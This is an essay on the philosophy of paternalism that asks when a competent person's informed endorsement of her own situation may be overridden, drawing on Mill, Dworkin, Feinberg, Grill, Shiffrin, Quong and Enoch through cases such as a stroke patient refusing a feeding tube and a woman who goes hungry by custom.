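# Paternalism toward people who endorse their own situation: when may informed consent be overridden?

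## Paternalism and the person who endorses her own situation

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or choice, without her consent, for her own good. Standard examples are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and a doctor keeping a grim diagnosis from a patient to spare her distress. The modern argument begins with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which held that society has no right to interfere in what concerns only a person herself and others who consent. Kalle Grill explains in *Paternalism* (2012) that Mill saw nothing wrong with reasoning with her.

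Few philosophers now think paternalism is always wrong or always permissible. Jessica Begon observes in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that many people who resent interference for their own good also want the state to prohibit slavery contracts, forbid the sale of heroin and require seatbelts, and even firm anti-paternalists tend to call paternalism only presumptively wrong. So the dispute is mostly about when that presumption is overridden. It is sharpest when a person endorses a situation that others think is bad for her. She endorses it if she has considered it and approves of it, whether or not she has formally consented to anything.

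Three such people recur in the literature. One is Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. His doctor explains that the operation carries minimal risks and substantial benefits. Bob understands her but refuses because he does not think the operation is worth the risk. He is competent, meaning that he is able to make this particular decision and so has the authority to make it. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Daniel Groll (2012) assumes everyone agrees that the doctor should leave Bob alone, though she may keep trying to change his mind.

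The second person is a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in her hair to the added safety of a helmet. The example comes from Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The third lives in a highly conservative society, perhaps in South Asia, where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat far more than they need. She does the same and defends it. David Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, takes the example from the philosopher Natalie Stoljar, who based it on reports by Serene Khader, a philosopher of feminism and development. Enoch also imagines a version of the woman who identifies with her preference so fully that no part of her wants to be rid of it. One obvious difference from the other cases is that someone else gains from her loss.

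### Dworkin's definition

On Dworkin's analysis, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing (or omitting) Z when:

1. Z interferes with the liberty or autonomy of Y;
2. X acts without Y's consent;
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or keep it from falling, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

Suppose Bob's doctor cuts into his body despite his refusal, and her only reason is that he will be better off with the tube. This meets all the conditions for paternalism, and Groll calls it a paradigm case. He adds that the doctor need not be callous. She may have taken Bob's refusal seriously and concluded that it was outweighed. Operating in secret before Bob had formed any view would also be paternalistic, since Dworkin's definition requires only that consent be absent, and a patient who doesn't know about an operation has not consented to it.

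The rider's case is harder to classify. A helmet law restricts her liberty without her consent, but legislators may have had several reasons for passing it, including the cost of treating head injuries, and Dworkin himself wonders whether "only because" is too strong. Grill raises the same problem with a ban on drunk driving, which protects both the drunk driver and everyone else on the road. Some philosophers respond by applying the word "paternalistic" to reasons rather than to acts or policies. They can then ask whether the rider's own good should count in favour of the law at all, without deciding whether the law as a whole is paternalistic.

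Whether outsiders would be treating the hungry woman paternalistically depends on what they propose to do and why. An aid worker who argues with her does not interfere with her. An agency that gave her family food only if she ate her share under supervision would be imposing a condition on her, which Dworkin lists among the clear forms of interference. This would be paternalistic if the agency did it for the sake of her health, but not if it did it only because her children need a living mother.

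The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whom Groll cites, defines paternalism without reference to welfare. On her definition, a person acts paternalistically if she takes over what another has the authority to do, thinking that she knows better or would do it better. Dworkin's definition suits cases like these three because in all of them the outsider worries about the person's good.

### The damaged bridge and the helmet

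Mill imagined a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese and there is no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would seize him to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him. Soft paternalists thus think that others may stop a person for her own good only when her choice is not sufficiently voluntary, or while they find out whether it is. Hard paternalists think that others may sometimes stop her even when her choice is voluntary and informed.

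Begon notes that the soft view is really a moderate anti-paternalism. Its name comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how voluntary a choice must be. Begon worries that people will set the threshold according to whom they already distrust, and so use the test as a pretext for blocking choices they dislike. The hungry woman is more exposed to this than Bob is. A doctor can check Bob's understanding in a few minutes, whereas an outsider baffled by the woman's choice may take that bafflement as evidence that nobody could have made it freely.

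Another distinction is between mistakes about means, where a person chooses something that defeats her own aims, and mistakes about ends, where the aims themselves are bad for her. If a rider cares more about safety than comfort but leaves her helmet at home, forcing her to wear it serves a goal she already has. Dworkin's rider has that goal weakly or not at all. She prefers the wind, so forcing a helmet on her implies that she prefers the wrong thing. Dworkin makes the same contrast with two people at a window. One believes that he will float gently to the ground, while the other knows that he will fall but thinks it important to be spontaneous. A paternalist who corrects only mistakes about means may restrain the first but must leave the second alone.

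Some writers also use "soft" and "hard" for this distinction, which causes confusion because the two distinctions can classify the same case differently. Ignorance of the facts usually makes a choice both less voluntary and worse as a means, so the distinctions agree in the bridge case. They may disagree about a driver who knows the statistics and prefers safety to convenience, but never fastens her belt because the benefit is remote and the nuisance is immediate. She is making a mistake about means, but it is much less clear whether she is acting involuntarily, and a soft paternalist has to settle that before interfering.

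### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd wrote that it turns, among other things, "a trespass into a dinner party". *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) describes giving consent as exercising a normative power, the power to change by one's own decision what is permissible or obligatory. An interference is not paternalistic if the person genuinely consents to it, so a surgeon may remove a consenting patient's organ without acting paternalistically. Bob has withheld his consent, so the operation remains impermissible by default, however good its prospects.

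The power of consent has limits. A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber, even eagerly, gives the robber no right to it. Even when consent makes an act permissible, it does not settle whether anyone ought to perform it. If Bob had agreed to the tube, his doctor could still have had medical reasons not to use it.

Enoch argues that people have the power to consent because autonomy is valuable. Someone whose consent made no difference to what others may do with their body or belongings could hardly be the author of their own life. He concedes that this explains little, since being the author of one's life is already close to having the power to consent. More usefully, he divides autonomy into sovereignty, which is having the last word about one's own affairs, and nonalienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments.

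An act can violate a person's sovereignty without alienating him from his life. Enoch describes a daughter who worries about her father's health and refuses to pass him the salt at dinner, even when he insists. What goes on his food is his decision, so she violates his sovereignty. But she does not alienate him from his life, because no deep commitment of his depends on salt.

Enoch compares two conscious patients who refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. One is terrified of needles and may well wish he weren't. The other is a Christian Scientist whose faith is close to the core of who she is. A doctor who transfuses either of them against their will overrides that patient's sovereignty. Enoch thinks the doctor wrongs the Christian Scientist more seriously, because the transfusion also violates a commitment she lives by.

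Bob looks more like the diner than like the Christian Scientist. He has weighed a risk and doesn't want to take it, and Groll's description doesn't tie his refusal to any deep commitment, so the case for respecting it rests mainly on sovereignty. The rider could resemble either one, depending on how much riding bareheaded means to her. The hungry woman seems to have both kinds of claim, because the plate is her own and she lives by the custom.

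Enoch's division also shows why an outsider achieves little by replying, "You would agree with me if you thought about it clearly." Hypothetical consent of this kind can sometimes meet the concern about alienation, because it may track what the person most deeply cares about. But it has no bearing on sovereignty, because if the decision is hers and she has made it, what she would have decided in other circumstances is irrelevant.

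### Three grounds for discounting an endorsement

An outsider can have three grounds for setting aside what a person says about her own life, and they are easy to confuse.

One ground for overriding her choice is that her endorsement was not informed or not voluntary. She lacks some fact, somebody is threatening her, or she is in no state to decide. The man at the bridge is the model case. This ground would also apply to the hungry woman if she believed that women's bodies need only half as much food as men's. The remedy is to inform her, remove the threat, or wait until she can decide, and then her choice stands.

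Another charge is that the endorsement is not really her own. She knows the facts and nobody is threatening her, but the way she formed the preference casts doubt on whose preference it is, and giving her more information would not remove that doubt. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives the example of a person who consents to risky surgery because novels, films, school lessons and her parents have all taught her that only productive lives are valuable, and that she can be productive only in work that her illness would end. Her preferences are genuine, but the post suggests that her consent may not be completely effective and that a surgeon who went ahead would not have acted well. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Richard Pettigrew (2024) reads Enoch as making a related claim about some adaptive preferences,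 which people form because better options are, or seem, unavailable. On this reading, choices that flow from those preferences lack the usual protection against interference. The charge is serious because one reason for deferring to people about their own lives is that their judgments are their own, as Khader notes in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*

The remaining ground is that she is wrong about her good. Khader's 2011 book takes this line on adaptive preferences. As the review of it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, sets out, she locates the trouble in a conflict between such preferences and basic flourishing, and denies that the people who hold them must lack autonomy or rationality. On that view the hungry woman's preference may be fully hers, and even a reasonable response to the options she has, and still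 be bad for her. (Khader wants outsiders to work out a remedy together with the women concerned, so she is no champion of simply overruling them.)

Only this last ground openly relies on a claim to know the woman's interests better than she does. Someone who says that a man has not noticed the rotten planks claims to know about the planks, and someone who says that an ideology produced a patient's preference claims to know where the preference came from. Either statement could be true even if the choice is excellent for the person who makes it.

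If a choice is uninformed, or not the person's own, that weakens an objection to interfering with it but does not yet supply a reason to interfere. A paternalist's reason has to be the person's good. In Mill's bridge example, the paternalist can appeal to the man's own aims, since he presumably wants to reach the other side alive. She cannot do the same when her complaint is that oppression has shaped a woman's aims. She then has to appeal to what the woman would want in fairer circumstances, or to some account of what is good for anybody, and either way she is still judging the woman's interests. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, sees a political danger in defining autonomy so that oppressed people lack it. Such definitions make them proper targets of paternalism, although what looks like an oppressed person's mistake about her interests is often a correct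 judgment of what she would lose from a change.

### Stopping other people, and objecting to the practice itself

Interference for one person's good can restrict someone else. Suppose a state bans the manufacture of cigarettes because smoking harms smokers. The ban restricts manufacturers, who may not smoke. Dworkin counts it as paternalism, of a kind he calls impure, because smokers who know the risks consent to them. This distinguishes the ban from a rule that stops a factory from polluting the air, since the factory's neighbours do not consent to the pollution. A rule against performing the risky surgery in the APA example would have the same structure as the cigarette ban, and so would a rule against a husband's taking food that his wife wants him to have, if the rule's purpose was to protect her.

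Refusing to act on someone's consent also differs from overriding her refusal, because the doctor who overrules Bob must operate on him against his will, while a surgeon who doubts her patient's consent need only decline to operate. Declining may not even interfere with the patient's liberty. Dworkin discusses a father who distrusts one child's handling of money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father does not seem to have interfered with the child's liberty. A patient may likewise have no claim on this particular surgeon's services. This argument would be harder to make for a law that forbade every surgeon to operate.

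Some objections have nothing to do with the person's good. Dworkin's example is dwarf tossing, a barroom contest in which people throw dwarfs, who wear helmets and are paid, as far as they can. One might want to ban it simply because it is wrong, without thinking that it injures or corrupts the dwarf. That position is legal moralism. Moral paternalism, by contrast, would ban an activity because it corrupts the person who takes part and so leaves her worse off. The distinction is less clear for anyone who believes, with Plato, that acting wrongly damages the soul.

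One critic of the hungry woman's situation may fear for her health. Another may think it unjust that men eat more than they need while women starve, and would think so even if the woman had judged her own interests perfectly. This second critic can agree with Enoch that the consent of the oppressed does not always justify their oppression, without claiming that the woman has made a mistake. But she could still harm the woman by intervening. Enoch warns that if going hungry is the woman's best option, taking it away without changing whatever made it the best adds insult to injury.

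## The view that a voluntary and informed choice settles the matter

Mill gave this view its classic statement in *On Liberty*, where he argued that a competent adult's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for using power over her against her will. In his view, others may reason with her, avoid her, and warn their friends about her, but they may not force or punish her, whether through the law or the pressure of public opinion.

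Mill made exceptions for children and, less defensibly, for whole societies he considered too backward to improve through free discussion. His principle is of little use in the hungry woman's case unless we drop the exception for societies, because anyone who wanted to overrule her could call her society backward.

### Mill's argument for an absolute ban

Mill was a utilitarian, someone who judges acts and rules by how much they contribute to people's well-being. He therefore had to show that compelling people for their own good does more harm than good, and did not appeal to an abstract right to be left alone. Dworkin reconstructs the reasoning in an early essay (1972), also called *Paternalism*. Restraint is bad, so anyone who proposes it must justify it. When a choice affects only the chooser, the interests of other people cannot justify restraint, which leaves only her own good. But compulsion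 either fails to promote her good or does damage that outweighs the benefit, so her own good is never enough to justify it.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that compulsion fails or backfires. Mill supports this claim by saying that a person cares more about her own life than almost anyone else does, and knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances. Society has to rely on general assumptions about what people want, which may be wrong. Even when they are right, officials who see her only from outside may misapply them to her case.

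A legislator may know the injury statistics better than a motorcyclist does, but he doesn't know how much she enjoys the wind. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, makes a similar point against people who call a seat-belt law a trivial imposition but would never stop a mountaineer. They assume that climbers get a lot out of mountaineering because they admire it themselves, and that drivers get nothing out of going without a belt because they see no value in it.

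The argument from self-knowledge is weak support for an absolute ban, though, because people know their own interests best only most of the time. Dworkin points out that Mill himself listed exceptions in his *Principles of Political Economy*. Mill thought that people without education are poor judges of its value, and that someone who makes an irrevocable decision about the distant future has no experience of what she is deciding about. (Ten replies that Mill concluded only that governments should offer things such as education, not force adults to accept them.) The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill gave the ordinary person the psychology of a middle-aged man who has fairly fixed desires and knows what makes him happy. If compulsion sometimes does more good than harm, a consistent utilitarian can defend only a presumption against it.

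Mill also had an argument that does not depend on people choosing well. He held that people develop judgment and self-control only by making choices, as muscles improve only with use. He also thought that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the best in itself. Dworkin thinks this explains why the ban on paternalism is absolute, since coercing someone for her own good denies that she is an independent agent, even if she ends up better off.

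This argument applies better to Bob and the rider than to the hungry woman. Mill wrote that someone who acts merely from custom makes no choice, and he thought most people of his time had stopped asking themselves what they preferred. A woman who eats less only because women do so would get little of the value he saw in choosing. But a supervised meal wouldn't give her more of it, because she would be obeying the agency instead of the custom. And if she has thought about the custom and defends it, she is following it intelligently, which Mill ranked well above following it mechanically.

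### The slave contract and the Mormon wives

Mill approved of courts that refused to enforce a contract by which a man sold himself into slavery, arguing that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". He thought people's voluntary choices should be left alone because a choice is evidence that the person finds what he has chosen desirable, or at least bearable, and because people generally do best when they pursue their good by their own means. A man who sells himself gives up all his later choices in a single act. From then on he stays because he has to, so his staying is no evidence that slavery suits him.

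Mill treated Mormon polygamy differently, although he disliked it intensely and thought it chained one half of the community for the benefit of the other. When a writer of the day proposed a "civilisade" against the Mormons, Mill answered that the women entered these marriages as voluntarily as women entered any other kind. Custom taught women that marriage was the one thing they needed, so it was not surprising that many would rather be one of several wives than not be a wife at all. The Mormons had moved to a remote place and were attacking nobody. Outsiders could send missionaries, and other countries did not have to recognise the marriages. But he thought nobody had a right to force the community to become civilised, as long as the sufferers did not ask outsiders for help and anyone who was dissatisfied was completely free to leave.

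Mill seems to respect the wives' consent to subjection but ignore the slave's. Ten answers that the slave gives up all his freedom permanently, whereas people who make ordinary contracts give up only part of theirs. That difference is real, and the condition that the wives be free to leave adds to it. A wife who stays when she could leave still gives some evidence of what she wants, but a slave's staying gives none because he cannot leave.

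The two passages also concern different kinds of action. A court that refuses to enforce a slave contract still lets a person serve a master for as long as he likes. Ten imagines a man who sells himself, comes to hate his condition after a few years, and refuses to obey. If the master then sues and wins, the state helps one person harm another who no longer consents. Refusing to help the master at least partly protects one person from another, so it is not a clear case of paternalism. A military expedition against the Mormons, by contrast, would have used force on people who, as far as Mill could tell, were satisfied.

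So the passages are broadly consistent, but only if Mill's point about slavery is that a slave's staying is no evidence of what he wants. That point has no bearing on Bob, who will not be trapped in a life he has come to hate. If Mill instead means that nobody may give up all her future freedom, his argument also rules out Bob's refusal of the feeding tube, because Bob will make no more choices once he is dead. The reading about evidence fits better with Mill's later suggestion that hardly any contracts, except those about money, should leave people with no way out.

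Two doubts remain about the Mormon case. A wife with no money and no family outside the settlement might be free to leave in name only. Enoch also criticises Mill for giving full weight to the women's preference even though Mill explains it by what custom had taught them.

### Feinberg's rising standard

Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, defends a position close to Mill's but bases it on a different foundation, personal sovereignty, which is a right that each person has over her own life. The philosopher Richard Arneson sets out this position in order to attack it in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005). On Feinberg's view, the right holds even when a person decides badly. If someone risks his life rashly, it is still his life, and "it belongs to him and to no one else".

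Feinberg holds that the right to choose belongs to the person as she is now, who has authority over her future self. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's view, their likely regret gives the state no ground for stopping them. He also lets a person sign away much of her future freedom, which makes a fully voluntary slave contract harder for him to rule out than it was for Mill.

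Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and he was willing to let governments tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Mill was stricter. He accepted taxes on alcohol to raise money, but thought a tax meant solely to make alcohol harder to get differed from prohibition only in degree.

Sovereignty protects only choices that are sufficiently voluntary. Grill, in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons* (2010), lists Feinberg's conditions for a perfectly voluntary choice: the person is competent, is not coerced or subtly manipulated, is not ignorant or mistaken, and is free of distorting circumstances such as excitement, strong emotion or time pressure. Hardly any choice meets all of these conditions, so Feinberg asked only that a choice be "voluntary enough". He set a higher standard when the possible harm was greater or harder to reverse, because he wanted to protect people from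 harms they had not truly chosen, and a slight confusion matters more when it could kill someone.

Feinberg held that an unreasonable choice can still be voluntary, but he treated unreasonableness as evidence that it is not. In *Social Philosophy* (1973), which reprints an essay he later recast for *Harm to Self*, he describes a policeman who sees a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe. The policeman may stop him by force, because there is a strong presumption that nobody would choose this voluntarily. An official tribunal must then find out whether the man is calm and competent and still wants to do it. If so, it must let him go without judging whether the choice is wise.

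In the same essay, a Mr. Roe asks a Dr. Doe for a drug that the doctor considers harmful. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, Feinberg sides with the doctor, because Roe would be mistaken about what he was swallowing. If Roe says that he wants to harm himself, he has to convince a panel that he is in his right mind. If he says that the pleasure is worth the harm, the state should normally leave him alone.

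Suppose Roe gives this last answer about two different drugs. He has understood what the doctor told him and nobody is pressing him, but he has not slept and he made up his mind in ten minutes. Feinberg used no such numbers, but say the choice is 70 per cent voluntary in each case. The first drug gives an hour's mild euphoria and carries a small chance of a day's nausea. The required level of voluntariness for that risk might be 40 per cent, so Roe may have the drug. The second gives the same euphoria and then kills him painfully. The required level might now be 95 per cent, and Roe's choice does not meet it, even though he understands both drugs equally well.

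The state may therefore stop him from taking the lethal drug, but not for good. It has to let him sleep, check that he isn't severely depressed, and ask him again. If his choice then reaches 95 per cent, it stands. But he will have trouble showing this in practice, because trading his life for an hour of mild pleasure suggests that something has gone wrong with his thinking. Feinberg did not think smoking suggested the same, since tobacco may cause cancer or heart disease only after decades of heavy use. Plenty of normal people knowingly take that risk, so he wanted the state to keep confronting smokers with the medical facts and not to ban smoking.

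Bob's refusal is lethal and irreversible, so it has to meet a very high standard. As Groll describes him, it probably does. The refusal of a real stroke patient who was frightened or exhausted might not, and doctors' competence tests have to account for that difference.

### Paternalism through the back door

Long before his attack on Feinberg, Arneson defended Mill's ban on paternalism in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980). He called an early version of Feinberg's theory a "very severe hedging" of the ban and argued that the ban was more attractive than the proposed replacements. He later changed sides and defended hard paternalism.

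Arneson argued in 1980 that a strict test of voluntariness tends to confuse voluntary choices with rational ones, and so permits others to interfere with anyone who acts against her own interests. Yet people express themselves through impulsive choices as well as through calm reflection. A rider might take off her helmet on a whim, as she does most things. She is excited and has not deliberated, so her choice falls short on two of Feinberg's conditions for voluntariness. But it may be entirely in character, and she would be a different person if she always weighed the risks first. Arneson thinks a society that wants people to try out different ways of living has to allow choices like hers and let her bear the consequences.

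Feinberg has a reasonable answer to part of this complaint, since his definition of voluntariness does not mention wisdom and he protects the version of Mr. Roe who prefers pleasure to health. But the complaint still applies to how officials would use the test. They may treat the oddness of a choice as evidence that it is not voluntary, so Begon's worry about pretexts remains, and the problem Ten found with seat belts returns as a problem about evidence.

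Mill applied a limited test of voluntariness. If a bridge might collapse but is not certain to, he would only warn a person who wants to cross it, unless that person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Ten concludes from such passages that Mill accepted a degree of soft paternalism. But Mill's test is easy to pass, and he did not say that it becomes stricter as the danger increases. An impulsive rider can usually reflect if she wants to, so she would pass Mill's test but might fail Feinberg's.

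The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope makes a charge similar to Arneson's but wants a different remedy. In *Is Public Health Paternalism Really Never Justified?* (2005), he says Feinberg tries to show that hard paternalism is unnecessary because soft paternalism can justify every reasonable restriction. Pope thinks this works only because Feinberg "stretches" soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are actually hard paternalism. He would prefer lawmakers to admit when they are overriding voluntary choices, so that others can criticise their reasons. Pope noted in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (2004) that people who confuse the two kinds may endorse a hard paternalist policy because they mistake it for soft paternalism, which is uncontroversial.

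The stretching could easily start with undue influence, which Ten counts among the things that impair a decision. Ten discusses an air hostess who had broken her company's rules and agreed in writing to let her manager cane her to avoid being dismissed or grounded. A court still convicted the manager of assault. Ten adds that some people also treat custom as undue influence, as when men fought duels only because they feared being called cowards. Anyone who accepts that can say the same of the hungry woman, and it is then hard to think of a customary choice that would count as voluntary.

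To tell real soft paternalism from cases where the label is stretched, a defender of Feinberg can ask whether the person could do anything to get her way. The man with the axe could, at least in principle, satisfy the tribunal, but a rider can do nothing to win an exemption from a helmet law. Even if the law's supporters are right that most riders don't appreciate the danger, it also stops those who do, and for them it is hard paternalism. This answers Pope, but the defender must then concede that many familiar safety laws need some other justification.

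### Grill's objections

Grill attacks the structure of the view. Someone who merely gives great weight to liberty thinks that a person's good can be a reason to interfere with her, though her liberty usually outweighs it. Feinberg makes the stronger claim that once a person's choice is voluntary enough, her good is no reason to interfere at all. Grill calls this the invalidation of reasons. He grants for the sake of argument that people are right about what is good for them, so his objections do not depend on anyone else knowing better.

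Grill starts with a new version of the bridge case. A calm, intelligent woman who wants to live has the same information about a bridge as the bystanders, but she has thought about it less carefully and wrongly concludes that it will hold. Her choice is highly voluntary by Feinberg's criteria, so it seems the bystanders have to let her fall. Feinberg can reply that the danger of death raises the standard of voluntariness and that her mistake puts her below it. Grill admits that this makes the view more reasonable, but thinks it makes interference depend on the wrong thing. He compares a carefully planned suicide with a five-person game of Russian roulette. The suicide is about five times as risky, so Feinberg would demand far less voluntariness from the players. Grill finds this absurd and thinks the value of the liberty at stake should matter more.

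A better reply is that the woman on the bridge has not chosen to fall. She is wrong about the bridge's strength, on which her life depends, and Feinberg wanted to protect people from harms they have not chosen. But the anti-paternalist then has to say which mistakes make a choice involuntary. If failing to foresee any bad result is enough, the test will protect only choices that turn out well, which is nearly what Arneson complained of in 1980. The anti-paternalist could instead count only mistakes about means. A mistake about the bridge's strength would then make the choice involuntary, but the walker would still decide how much danger a short cut is worth.

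In another of Grill's cases, someone makes a fully voluntary choice to attempt a spectacular stunt that endangers her own health and poses a small risk to a passer-by. Neither risk alone would justify stopping her, but the two together would. She may even agree with those who would stop her about how much her own health matters, and object only because she cares less about the passer-by. The anti-paternalist must ignore the risk to her health and let the stunt go ahead, which Grill considers plainly wrong.

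This case is less damaging to the anti-paternalist than the bridge. The stuntwoman can accept that the danger to her health is a reason for her not to perform without accepting that it gives anyone else a reason to use force, because her health is hers to risk. If the danger to the passer-by is too small to justify stopping a stunt that is perfectly safe for the performer, it is not obvious why the same danger should be enough when the performer is willing to get hurt. This will not convince someone who already thinks that voluntarily accepted risks should count, but Grill's example gives the anti-paternalist no new reason to think so.

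Grill also asks why adults should be treated so differently from young teenagers. Controlling her own life is valuable to a thirteen-year-old too, and adults take that value seriously while still weighing it against her safety. He sees no reason to stop weighing the two when she grows up. The obvious answer is that sovereignty is a kind of authority, not just a good that one can have more or less of. Someone must have the final say over a child's affairs, and her parents have it until she can manage those affairs herself, when it passes to her. Grill would reply that the ability to manage them develops gradually, so this answer only moves the difficulty to the point where authority passes to her.

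Grill's best objection concerns what happens at that point. Suppose a person is trying to kill herself, and the reason to save her life is much stronger than the reason to respect her liberty. If her choice is slightly less voluntary than the standard requires, both reasons count and stopping her is clearly right. But one more small piece of information could make her choice voluntary enough, and then the reason to save her life would disappear and stopping her would be clearly wrong. Grill doubts that anyone can make sense of such a jump.

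Suppose the reason to save her has a strength of 10, the reason to leave her alone has a strength of 4, and voluntariness runs from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.9. The case for stopping her is 10 − 4 = +6 below the threshold and 0 − 4 = −4 above it, where the reason to save her no longer counts. The drop always equals the strength of the reason that disappears, so it is largest when the most is at stake. Raising the threshold for dangerous acts, as Feinberg does, moves the drop but doesn't make it smaller.

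One defence is that people have to draw lines somewhere. A walker must either judge a bridge safe enough to cross or take the long way round. Grill accepts this for walkers and courts, but Feinberg claimed to describe valid principles for an ideal legislator, and someone who weighs all the reasons does not need this line. A defender can also appeal to authority again. Nobody finds it incomprehensible that a candidate who wins an election by one vote gets the whole office. But people accept this largely because they need a clear result, which is a practical reason of the kind Grill has set aside.

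Grill himself suggests a better solution, in which the person's good counts for less as her choice becomes more voluntary. In the simplest version, one multiplies the strength of the reason to save her by 1 minus the voluntariness of her choice.

| Voluntariness | Case for stopping her, threshold at 0.9 | Case for stopping her, sliding scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +6 | +1 |
| 0.89 | +6 | −2.9 |
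| 0.91 | −4 | −3.1 |
| 1.00 | −4 | −4 |

The sliding scale removes the jump but keeps the attractive idea in Feinberg's rising standard that more dangerous choices must be more voluntary. With these numbers, a choice is safe from interference once its voluntariness passes 0.6. If the reason to protect her had a strength of 40, the threshold would be 0.9, and if it had a strength of only 5, the threshold would be 0.2.

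The problem with the sliding scale is that almost no choice is perfectly voluntary, so a person's good would count at least a little against nearly everything she decides. If Bob's refusal scored 0.95 for voluntariness and the reason to save his life had a strength of 100, that reason would still count for 5 after the reduction and would outweigh a reason of 4 for respecting his liberty. Anyone who accepts the sliding scale and still wants the doctor to leave Bob alone has to say that cutting into an unwilling man is far worse than holding someone back from a bridge for a minute.

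## The view that overriding is disrespectful even when it helps

Mill's case for leaving people alone rested largely on the claim that compulsion fails or backfires. But suppose Bob's doctor gives him the feeding tube against his will, and he lives for years and is better off by any sensible measure. Feinberg would say that she trespassed on something that belonged to him. Later philosophers have asked more exactly what she did wrong, if she was right about what was good for him.

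### Taking over and looking down

Perhaps she wronged him by making a decision that was his to make, because she thought she would make it better. Shiffrin worked out this idea in an essay of 2000, and Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, reproduces her definition. On it, A behaves paternalistically towards B if:

1. A aims to affect (or avoid affecting) B or the area in which B may legitimately act;
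2. A substitutes her own judgment or agency for B's;
3. the matter concerns B's own interests, or something else that B legitimately controls;
4. A does this because she thinks her judgment or agency in the matter is, or probably is, in some respect better than B's.

None of this requires A to restrict B's liberty, or even to care about B's good. Shiffrin therefore applies the word "paternalism" to much more than interference with a person for her own good. Begon collects Shiffrin's examples. Someone refuses to help a friend put up shelves because he thinks the friend ought to learn carpentry and never will without a push. Someone else hides the cigarettes of a smoker who has agreed that she wants to stop. He shares her view of what is good for her and distrusts only her willpower. A park ranger forbids a difficult climb because the climber's spouse would be grief-stricken if the climber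 died. A man at a conference interrupts a questioner because he thinks he can put her point more eloquently.

Begon notes that few philosophers share Shiffrin's intuitions about the ranger and the interrupter, but those intuitions show what she objects to. The interrupter may well improve the question, but he has still taken over something that was the questioner's to do. For Shiffrin, it makes no difference whether he did it for the questioner's sake, for the audience's or out of vanity.

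Whether he distrusted her does matter. Shiffrin uses this to defend the unconscionability doctrine, under which courts may refuse to enforce grossly one-sided contracts. Critics call the doctrine paternalistic towards the weaker party. She replies that a court can refuse because the state does not want to help one person exploit another, without judging the weaker party's competence. The philosopher Peter de Marneffe objects that this lets the state escape the charge of paternalism too easily. If only the motive matters, a law escapes the charge whenever legislators have some other motive, however weak, and an excellent justification does not help if it was not what moved them.

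The political philosopher Jonathan Quong offered a narrower account in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). As Begon reports it, A acts paternalistically if she tries to advance B's welfare, interests or values in some decision because she makes a negative judgment about B's ability to do so herself. The judgment must be about B's practical reasoning, willpower or control over her emotions. Quong does not count a blameless lack of information, so a bystander who assumes that the man at the damaged bridge hasn't noticed the damage makes no negative judgment about him.

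Quong thinks such acts are wrong because of what they imply about B's status. He borrows John Rawls's idea that people have a moral power to plan, revise and rationally pursue their own conception of a good life. Paternalists treat another adult as if she lacked this power, at least for the moment, while still trusting their own. Quong prefers this argument to one based on autonomy, which he thinks would permit too much paternalism, because someone who values autonomy may interfere to protect it. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, thinks Quong gave up on autonomy too quickly, since an argument based on it would permit only weak interventions of strictly limited scope.

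Quong's account explains why Bob, though healthy and glad to be alive, might still be furious years later that his doctor treated him like a child. The account is less convincing when applied to laws. De Marneffe points out that governments constantly substitute their judgment for that of citizens, for example when they set speed limits, and hardly anyone takes this as an insult. A legislator may vote for a helmet law thinking only that motorcyclists make the same kinds of mistakes as everyone else, including himself. Fox (2019) adds that a real paternalist acts out of care for the person, which makes the insult milder and partly excuses her when she is misguided.

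### Enoch's objection

In *What's Wrong with Paternalism*, Enoch (2016) doubts that the paternalist's judgment can be the problem. He uses Quong's example, in which a friend asks to borrow £50 and the lender is sure the friend will spend it on heroin. Suppose the lender has excellent evidence and is right. Whether the friend will choose badly, or is even able to choose well, is a question of fact, so the lender should believe what the evidence supports. It is hard to see how he could wrong his friend by believing something true for good reasons.

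One could reply that people need more evidence for a belief when more is at stake morally, so a belief that demeans a friend must meet a higher standard. Enoch argues that replies of this kind fail. In any case, this one would help only when the evidence was weak, and sometimes it is strong, as when a lender has watched a friend spend the same kind of loan the same way six times.

Enoch concludes that the wrong lies in acting on the belief. He draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's notion of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024) retells Raz's example of Ann, a banker who has to decide on an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment, though it has no bearing on whether the investment is good. In Enoch's view, a friend's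 autonomy similarly gives a lender a reason not to base his decision on the friend's good. The friend can ask why his spending is the lender's business, and the lender does wrong if he decides on that basis anyway.

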